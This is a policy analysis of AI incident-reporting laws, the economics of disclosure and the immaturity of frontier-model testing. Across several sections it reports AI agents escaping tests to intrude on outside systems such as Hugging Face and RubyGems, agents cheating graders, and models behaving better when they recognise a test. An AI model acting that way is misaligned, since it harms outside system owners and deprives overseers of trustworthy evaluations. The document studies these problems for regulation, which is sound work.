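OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. It did not formally report an earlier episode, in May 2026, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside security researchers revealed that episode in September, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not formally reported it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its models turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

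Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading may be wrong, but the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to count. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The regulator would learn more from a rule that specified which events to report, such as any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer, than from one that lets the company judge how serious an incident was.

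California's definition is clearer but narrower. Like the one in Anthropic's federal proposal, it generally requires injury, death or catastrophic harm, except in some cases of deception. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion and that Senator Wiener considers this gap a mistake. New York's definition is nearly the same, so the state's 72-hour deadline would not have applied to the intrusion either.

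#### The dispute over research

Another difficulty for the Commission's case is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The incidents at both companies happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources believe the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

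The lawyers' reading is strong for an unreleased model, since the Act explicitly mentions testing. It is weaker for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could also examine how a company responded to what it learned from a test. If a developer learned from an escape that its models attack outside systems and later released a similar model without reassessing the risk, the failure would concern a product on the market. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, not an agent that escaped by accident.

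If the lawyers win, Europe's AI Office will have few powers over a model during the months when only its developer can use it. California's emergency office would then receive information in quarterly summaries that the AI Office could not demand.

#### Complaints in California

Outsiders have also tried to use SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the allegation, which is not a finding by the state. The Midas Project could make the same accusation about a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 the attorney general could seek a penalty if the accusation was correct.

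Starting in January 2027, California must publish anonymized summaries of critical incidents. A low total would be hard to interpret because it could mean that developers had few serious incidents, that they failed to report some, or that the definition of a critical incident excluded most of what went wrong.

### What the laws changed

Companies already did much of what these laws require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before any of these duties applied, and developers can meet SB 53's reporting requirement with an ordinary system card if it contains the right information. New York's legislators acknowledged in the RAISE Act that the major developers had made frameworks an industry practice, but found that "not all developers" provided consistent and sufficient information. Counting published frameworks would therefore overstate the laws' effect, because many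 companies had written theirs without being required to.

Changes to those frameworks are harder to attribute to the law. The Future of Life Institute noticed that companies updated them as legal deadlines approached. The law may have affected the timing of these updates, and perhaps their content, but the companies also had new models to assess.

The laws probably did more to change who gets the information and when. OpenAI's report to the AI Office on the Hugging Face intrusion looks like an effect of the Act, because the Act requires such reports. Anthropic had no clear legal duty to search its test records and announce what it found, so its disclosure was mainly voluntary. The best evidence of a legal effect is the Commission's follow-up in October and November. Officials who found the voluntary documents inadequate could insist on better ones, and both companies replied.

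The state laws should also make late reports rarer. A developer must now publish its report by the time it deploys a model, so Google would risk breaking the law if it repeated its three-week Gemini 2.5 Pro delay with a model above the threshold. One possible loophole is that a release doesn't count as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might describe an early public release that way, though it would have trouble defending the description if anyone could sign up.

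The EU's rule on training data shows that a disclosure duty may achieve little without enforcement. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so. Euractiv reports that many published only sketchy information or none. In August 2026 the Commission contacted more than 30 companies that had not published the summary or had ignored its informal questions, and asked how they complied with the copyright rules. If most of them now publish full summaries, the power to fine will have improved compliance.

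Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The hack seems a likelier reason for the change than any experience with the law, which hadn't covered the hack.

### When silence pays

If a company cares only about money, it gains by hiding a finding when the benefit of silence exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. For example, a developer might have $50 billion in annual revenue and face a 10 per cent chance that officials discover what it left out.

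| | Maximum fine | Expected cost of silence at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| EU | $1.5 billion (3% of $50 billion) | $150 million |

The European penalty of $150 million is 1,500 times the Californian penalty of $100,000. This company takes in $100,000 in about a minute and $150 million in a little over a day.

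Suppose that disclosure would delay a launch and cost the company $10 million. The EU's maximum fine would deter the company from staying silent if the chance of detection were above 0.67 per cent. A single Californian fine would not, even if detection were certain, because the company would pay $1 million to save $10 million. California would have to prove more than ten violations for the fines to exceed the savings.

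These figures assume the maximum fines, but the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. A fine one-tenth of the maximum would reduce the expected cost to $15 million. But the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn. If the EU provided a fifth of the company's revenue, losing that market for a month would cost about $830 million. Customers, investors and employees may also punish a company for concealment, which is probably the main reason a large developer would take SB 53 seriously.

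Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a required report is missing on the day a model comes out, as the Midas Project's complaint shows. An internal incident may never come to light, and it took a group of independent researchers about four months to expose the RubyGems episode. A regulator would need its largest fines for the breaches that are hardest to find, but the state laws set the same maximum fine for an unreported incident as for a missing web page.

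Governments can also raise the chance of detection. If Illinois's auditors increased it from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of a first violation would rise from $0.1 million to $0.5 million, still very little for a company of this size. The same increase in Europe would raise the expected cost from $150 million to $750 million. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for the EU to be able to check what developers declare about themselves, including the computing power used in training and the results of tests, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

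## What economics and other industries show about disclosure rules

A company that reports nothing can lose sales even when no law requires disclosure, because customers may assume the worst. Two economists showed in 1981 that this pressure could, in theory, make every company but the worst reveal what it knows. In that case, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying.

### Why silence should give a company away

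Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later at no cost. If the seller labels a box as holding at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. They assume that a box with no label is empty.

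The same reasoning applies to AI developers if their models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and customers pay according to the safety they expect. When nobody publishes test results, customers expect 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Those that haven't published now average 25, so developers between 25 and 50 publish too, and the average drops to 12.5. This continues until every developer above zero has published. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

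Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* and pointed out that the sceptical reader could be a regulator dealing with a company. But the regulator must be able to tell when the company is withholding something.

AI customers usually can't check a developer's claims themselves. To check a claim that a model gave novices no help with a pathogen, they would need the tested version, the questions and a group of novices. Grossman's result also excludes claims too vague to check, such as a doctor's boast of being the best in the world or a developer's statement that "our safeguards are robust." A careful developer gains little by publishing a good result if a careless one can make the same claim. Outside evaluators with access to company records can restore some of the pressure to disclose by confirming which results are real.

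### Two reasons to stay silent

Unravelling can stop early even when nobody lies. One reason is cost, since publishing takes staff time, may delay a launch and can help rivals. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out the standard model. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, and let T be the safety level at which it doesn't care whether it publishes. Publishing leaves it with T − 10. If it stays silent, customers group it with everyone between 0 and T, who average T/2. So:

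T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20.

Developers below 20 publish nothing, and customers value them all at 10, whether their true level is 2 or 18. The other 80 per cent publish and pay the cost. Customers pay an average of 50 whatever anyone publishes, so publishing leaves developers 8 points worse off on average. As a group, they would prefer a custom of publishing nothing, and the handful of frontier developers could settle into one more easily than thousands of smaller firms could.

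Smith notes that critics often object to the model's use of the same disclosure cost for every firm. For AI, the cost probably rises with the danger, because a report that an AI model can take over a corporate network invites lawsuits and attention from regulators. Firms would then hide more of the worst results.

The other reason to stay silent comes from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose publishing is free, but there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has no test result, and it can't prove that it has none. The developers without results average 50. Those hiding a result below T make up 0.7 × T/100 of all developers and average T/2. Customers value a silent developer at the average of the two groups, and a developer at the threshold gets the same price either way:

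T = (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × T/100 × T/2) ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × T/100)

This simplifies to 0.0035T² + 0.3T − 15 = 0, so T is about 35.4. Developers with results below that level hide among those that have none, and they make up about 45 per cent of the silent group. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, attributes this to the "benefit of doubt" that outsiders give silent developers. If the chance of having no result drops to 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 24. At 1 per cent, developers with results below 9 can still hide.

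The model in which disclosure is costly probably fits Anthropic or OpenAI better, since outsiders know that they test for dangerous abilities. Dye's model fits developers that have published no safety framework, because outsiders can't tell whether they ran the tests.

It also shows why a duty to test matters. If a law required every developer to run certain tests, and the public knew that they had, people would take silence as a sign of bad results even without a duty to publish. If a law required publication but not testing, silence would mean that a developer had run no tests. Customers would then value a silent developer at 50 instead of 35, which would increase the reward for not testing.

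Real companies disclose more bad news than these models predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) suggests that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure can also lead companies to disclose bad news regularly. Jiang adds that companies are more likely to release bad news after a competitor does. Anthropic's search of its test records after the Hugging Face intrusion fits that pattern.

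### When the victim isn't the customer

All this assumes that a bad product harms the people who pay for it. When it harms other people instead, customers may pay the same price even after reading an alarming report. A safe developer then gains little by publishing, and customers have little reason to avoid a dangerous one that stays silent. A high score on a hacking test could even attract customers who want to test their own defences.

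Unravelling should therefore work best for faults that hurt the customer, such as an agent that follows malicious instructions planted in a web page, and worst for the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 and similar laws cover. Compulsory reports don't fully solve this problem, because someone still has to act on them. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff found in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory food labels are usually better at filling gaps in buyers' knowledge than at reducing harm to the environment or to other people's health. For catastrophic AI risk, the readers who matter most are probably regulators, insurers and the people who defend computer networks.

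### Do people distrust silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. The theory predicts that the first player will reveal everything except perhaps a 1. Instead, players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones because they expected guessers to be too trusting. They were right on average, since many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence without repeated feedback.

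The officials and researchers who read AI safety reports are probably harder to fool than these guessers, but they get little of the feedback that would teach them how suspicious to be. They may not learn what a silent developer knew unless someone leaks it or sues, perhaps years later.

Sceptical readers can also be wrong to take silence as a sign of danger. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary grading scheme for restaurants, found that the better restaurants with an A grade often didn't display it. The weaker A restaurants and the better B restaurants displayed their grades to stand out, while the best could rely on their reputation. A famous AI laboratory might skip a report for the same reason.

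A legal duty to disclose can change what people buy even when voluntary disclosure already works fairly well, as happened with salad dressing. The United States made nutrition labels compulsory for most foods under a 1990 law. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't. A careful shopper could guess that an unlabelled dressing was fatty, but not how fatty, because the unlabelled ones varied widely. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once they had to carry a label.

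This resembles the model in which developers at 2 and at 18 look the same. By analogy, if disclosure were a legal duty, the public would learn the most about the AI developers that now publish the least. But nobody can yet measure the risk that a model will help a terrorist as cheaply and consistently as a laboratory can measure the grams of fat in each bottle.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

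In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to have restaurants display hygiene grade cards in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied inspections from 1996 to 1998 and the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. The cards raised hygiene scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 per cent.

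Later research challenged the famous hospital result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, and that admissions had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same "effect" there. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall was still clear in comparison with central and northern California, though not with the rest of southern California, where the cards might have improved hygiene too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the decline before the cards. The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues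 didn't re-examine them.

The most useful result for choosing between voluntary and binding rules comes from comparing cities within the county. Some cities were slow to make display compulsory, so their restaurants got the same grade cards from the same inspectors but could choose whether to show them. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as in the ones that required display. Jin and Leslie caution that owners may have been preparing for display to become compulsory.

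This result offers only limited support for voluntary standards, because only the display was voluntary. Inspections were compulsory, officials assigned the grades, and every restaurant used the same card. Diners could therefore be fairly sure that a restaurant with no card in the window had received one and chosen not to show it. The AI equivalent would be compulsory government tests with optional publication, which few defenders of voluntary standards want.

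Grading also depended on the inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project reports signs that inspectors became more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Unlike restaurants, which can't choose their inspector, AI developers could choose their auditor under the FRONTIER Act.

### Chemical plants

The chemical industry resembles AI more closely in one important way, because its accidents and pollution hurt people who never bought the product. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but faced no explicit sanction if they didn't.

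Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996 and found that members improved more slowly. Members may have differed from other companies in ways that made improvement harder, so this doesn't show that joining increased emissions, but it is hard to reconcile with an effective programme. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

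The industry disputed the study's relevance. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry had by then replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks. The 2000 study covers only the years without sanctions, so it can't show how much difference the reforms made.

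The White House's Joint Commitment for AI developers looks like a mixture of the two versions, with outside evaluators but no stated penalty. Six AI developers can watch each other closely, whereas a chemical trade association with well over a hundred members may not notice that one of them is cheating. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that a whole industry can suffer for one company's failure. This gives the developers a shared reason to monitor each other, but it also tempts each one to leave the monitoring to the others.

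King and Lenox could check the industry's promises only because a law made chemical plants disclose their emissions. Congress passed it in 1986, also in response to Bhopal. Larger plants must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law doesn't limit releases, but reported releases fell by almost half in roughly the first decade. Polluters' share prices also dropped when the first figures came out.

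It is hard to say how much of the fall publication caused. Other pollution laws became stricter in the same years, and companies often estimate their own releases, so some of the reported improvement may not be real. Still, the inventory is probably the best precedent for AI disclosure, because it gave neighbours, journalists and investors information they could act on when customers had little reason to care.

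Its method would suit AI incidents better than AI test scores. A tonne of benzene is the same amount every year, so anyone can follow the trend at a plant. Developers replace their tests too often for scores to show a trend, but they could count how many times their agents entered an outsider's computer without permission.

### Reports that nobody uses

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of compulsory disclosure, which they called a "spectacular failure" in 2011. They argue that people mostly don't read what companies must tell them about mortgages, medical treatment or privacy, and can't make good use of it when they do. Each new disclosure also leaves people less attention for the others. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. These requirements can take the place of a rule that would solve the problem.

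The argument that people don't read disclosures is weaker for AI, because a few hundred specialists can study a safety report and warn everyone else. The reports could still overload the office that receives them if it is short of staff. The worry that disclosure will displace other regulation applies fully to AI, since a legislature that has made developers describe a danger may feel that it has dealt with it.

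Published scores can also make behaviour worse. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study which concluded that report cards for heart surgery had reduced overall welfare because of how hospitals selected patients. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest people. An AI developer could improve its safety scores by choosing easier tests or trying less hard to draw out a model's abilities, which is a good reason for someone else to set the tests.

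Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic. Their 2007 book *Full Disclosure* argues that disclosure works when people receive simple, relevant information as they make a decision, and when companies notice and respond to the resulting changes in behaviour. Ho and colleagues note that the Los Angeles grade cards were their model. The doubtful hospital result weakens that example but doesn't refute the general idea.

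For AI, these conditions suggest several reports with different deadlines rather than one long document published on release day. An official deciding whether to ask for a delay needs the test results before release. A hospital's security team needs to know quickly that a new model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, but it doesn't need the rest of a long report. A business choosing between two models needs their results in the same format.

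Disclosure can lead to stronger rules rather than displace them. A law passed in 2000 required the US government to publish how likely different cars were to roll over. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit it with encouraging the minimum rollover standards that followed in 2005. Regulators had five years to learn from the published ratings before setting those standards. Rollover risk also changes slowly between model years, so the ratings were still useful when the standards arrived.

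## Whether testing methods are ready to be written into law

AI testers have no measurement as settled as a car's rollover rating. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI's January 2026 announcement of its draft guidance, states that consistent practices for valid, reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Opponents of binding standards can therefore quote the government's own laboratory when they argue that the science is too young. They are right about many tests, but a law can require different things from a test, and some of those requirements need much less mature science than others.

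### How hard the testers try

Models process text in small units called *tokens*, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best 2026 models' estimated *time horizon* on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when models had 10 million tokens or more.

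If a law restricted models with a time horizon above eight hours, the same model could fall on either side of the line depending on how many tokens the tester let it use. A developer that wanted a low score could simply set a small token budget. The law could fix the budget, but newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed budget would understate the newest models' abilities the most. Extra tokens also don't help on every test. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI wants testers to report scores at several budgets, so that readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

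The format of the questions can also hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI gave to its o3 model and the older o1. The models had to pick the one right answer to each question, and both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later made them identify every right answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader would still have concluded that the new model was no better than the old one.

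### Few tasks, soon solved

Long tasks are expensive because someone has to write them and then pay experts to do them. UK AISI's set of hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with a low cap on tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

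METR has the same trouble with its software tasks. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. As models approach the top of a test, the result also depends more on how the testers analyse it. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those for older ones changed less. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

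### Scores without the ability

An AI agent can earn credit for a task without doing it. In late 2025 NIST published a study in which CAISI searched the records of its past tests for such cheating. CAISI counted an agent as cheating if it got hold of the solution or satisfied the automatic grader without meeting the purpose of the task. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, at least 4.8 per cent of the records showed a success that came from cheating. On two other benchmarks the figure was 0.3 per cent or less.

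Errors of that size would rarely change a verdict, but newer models have produced much larger ones. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this time at a 50 per cent success rate, and got three very different answers:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
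| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The experts could reach a useful conclusion without a reliable estimate in hours, but a law that set a limit in hours would have needed one.

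Every model tested in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder puts the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, since they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore read through test records by hand before publishing a score. A law with a short deadline for results could leave too little time for this review, which makes the results trustworthy.

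### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for this. Anthropic's researchers, for example, looked for internal signs that a model had recognised a test. These appeared on about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16 per cent of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

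It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, reports that one DeepSeek model acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent when it didn't. But the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer but still took the unsafe action.

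Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented example to show how this could undermine a legal limit. In the example, the law allows a model to deceive its users in at most 10 per cent of cases, and a model does so in 5 per cent of tests. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25 per cent, so a model that passed is breaking the limit. A finding that a model *can* do something dangerous is more reliable, because testers have seen it happen.

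Outside testers have already had clean results from which they could conclude little. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in a forum thread by Ivanov, Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests but drew little from this because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers now need to see more of a model's inner workings.

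### Twelve out of twenty

Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve more than half of a certain class of hacking tasks. Testers choose 20 such tasks, and a new model solves 12, or 60 per cent, which looks like enough to trigger the rule.

But another 20 tasks of the same kind would probably give a different score. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. With a score p = 0.6, n = 20 tasks and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

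(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.39 to 0.78

The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent. A model whose true rate was exactly 50 per cent would solve 12 or more tasks about a quarter of the time. This uncertainty would give the developer's lawyers most of what they needed to contest the decision.

Legislators could decide who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that the true rate is above half, the model must solve at least 15 of the 20 tasks. If the developer has to show that it is below half, the model can solve at most five. Any score from six to 14 leaves the question open. More tasks would help, since a score of 60 out of 100 gives a range of 50.2 to 69.1 per cent, which is just above half. But 100 tasks would be a lot to require, because one of the best-equipped institutes in the world has only six long ones.

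The law could avoid the statistics by making the score itself the trigger, so that 11 out of 20 counts whatever the true rate is. Driving tests work roughly this way. The developer would then have a strong reason to use a low token cap or an easier set of tasks, and the examiner would have to control every condition that affects the score.

A duty to report the result (12 of 20 tasks solved) and the test conditions raises none of these difficulties. A regulator can check both against the test records, and nobody has to decide what 60 per cent means before publishing it. If a second laboratory then runs 80 similar tasks under the same conditions and the model solves 48, anyone can add the results to get 60 out of 100. Readers need to know the conditions to tell whether the two results can be combined.

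The report should also state what the score is meant to represent. NIST's February 2026 *New Report* on statistical methods distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider class of similar questions. The interval above is for the wider class. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would give a more precise estimate of how well the model does on those tasks, but could leave considerable uncertainty about how well it does on others.

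### Reporting, procedure and results

The law could therefore set three kinds of standard for the same test.

| Standard | What it would require for the 20 tasks | State of the methods in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | State the score, the number of tasks and attempts, and the conditions | Usable for benchmarks now |
| Procedure | Keep practice tasks separate from scored ones, repeat each task, check the records for cheating | Usable for simple benchmarks; less settled for agents and uplift studies |
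| Results | Add safeguards, or delay release, above a set score | Mostly not ready |

STREAM, a template for reporting biology and chemistry tests, has 28 criteria. Its first version appeared in August 2025 and grew out of a checklist that one of its authors had published in 2024. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers, many of the criteria took only a few sentences. Each criterion has a minimum version and a fuller one, so a law could start by requiring only the minimum.

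Reed and colleagues compared the template with reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report had an example that at least partly met the criterion, so it is hard to argue that those 16 are impossible to meet. But no report's account of a single test came close to that total, and the best one in the Gemini report met only five of 19. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

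Some items still need judgement. Reed and colleagues assessed most tests twice, discussed their disagreements and sometimes had to vote. Penalties should therefore apply first to items that are hard to dispute, such as the number of tasks or the exact version of the model.

Testing procedures are harder to write into law. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total. This is sensible, but it would leave only four to six of our 20 tasks for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a statute that fixed them would often worsen the problem of small samples. Its guidance also leaves out uplift studies, attacks on safeguards and tests of agents, which are the tests a law on catastrophic risk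 would need most.

Broad requirements can work sooner than rules that prescribe specific tests. The EU's code of practice already expects signatories to show that their tests are sound, that the results apply outside the laboratory, and that others can reproduce them. Legislators could also specify what outside testers may see. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that policymakers standardise this access.

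Most standards based on test results should not be written into law yet, but seeing a model do something dangerous in a test is much better evidence than seeing it fail. A model looks weaker than it is when given too few tokens, and may look safer than it is when it recognises a test. Cheating is the main error that makes a model look more capable than it is, and people can check for it. A law could reasonably require a developer to respond when testers confirm that a model has taken over a simulated network, but it shouldn't declare a model safe because the model failed that test.

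### How long standards take

Formal standards bodies are slow. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Meeting it wouldn't have settled how to test a frontier model, because those standards concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The EU's code of practice, drafted outside that system, took about ten months.

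NIST's record is mixed. It produced a second draft of its guidelines on misuse in January 2025, within six months of the first. The international network's July 2026 guidance still cited the January draft of NIST's benchmark practices. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot to speed up formal standards by giving committees a "zero draft" to work from. For AI testing, it first asked for comments on an outline of the draft.

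UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon on hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it grows about sixfold in a year and about 200-fold in three. A list of tests that took three years to agree on would be obsolete by the time it was published, whereas a list of things to report would have aged much less.

### Whether to wait for better methods

Immature methods are a better argument for rules that officials can change easily than for having no rules, because testers often find their mistakes by reading one another's work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its staff had run a well-known coding benchmark with internet access while other testers had run it without. The benchmark's documentation set no clear rule. CAISI noticed the difference only because the other testers had posted full records of their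 tests, and scores alone would not have revealed it.

A legal duty could produce more of this evidence, and it would protect findings that are inconvenient for developers. METR needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff before it could publish its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

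Compulsory reports could make unreliable scores look official. A low score from a test run with too few resources could reassure people who never read the conditions. Developers might also replace uplift studies with automatically graded quizzes, and the international network warns that automatic grading already leads testers to favour whatever is easy to score. These risks are reasons to require companies to publish the test conditions beside each score and explain which threat each test represents. If outside laboratories still couldn't reproduce most results after two or three years of such reports, the claim that reporting improves the science would look doubtful.

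### Rules that change every year

The statute could contain only the lasting duties to report tests, keep records and not mislead. An annex, revised every year, could list the details to report and the procedures to follow. The tests should stay out of both, because even a yearly list would lag behind the models. Governments could instead keep new test questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that interpret images.

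Evaluation institutes are the obvious bodies to draft the annex. UK AISI, for example, is already trying to find the smallest token budget that gives an informative result. A regulator or minister would then adopt their draft or publish reasons for changing it. If the regulator or minister missed the deadline, the old version would stay in force.

In the United States, the 60 days CAISI allowed for comments on its benchmark draft would fit easily into a year, but if the annex counted as a significant federal rule, review and comment would leave only about four months to gather evidence and draft the text. Congress would probably have to give the annex a shorter process.

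Yearly changes also make it harder to follow a trend. UK AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, although it knows that the cap understates what models can do. The annex could call for two scores, one under conditions that rarely change and one from the testers' best effort.

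## The United States in 2026: a voluntary scheme backed by other powers

No federal law requires an American developer to show a frontier model to the government before releasing it. In June 2026 President Trump asked developers to do so voluntarily. By the end of that month Anthropic had withdrawn two models and OpenAI had held one back, both because officials wanted them to. The events that followed are the best available evidence of how much a company's consent means when the government can punish it for refusing.

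| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | The company's statement, and the letter itself |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 | The company's announcement |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts its restrictions on Anthropic | The company's statement |
| 8 July | Officials let OpenAI launch GPT-5.6 broadly | A press report |
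| 31 July | Date on the finished review framework | The government's own list of records |
| By August | CAISI stops publishing its reports on AI systems | A press report, and questions from Congress |
| 12 October | The White House plans to supervise CAISI's senior staff | Unnamed officials |
| 30 October | The government refuses to release the framework | Its letter to the group that sued |

### What the order asks for

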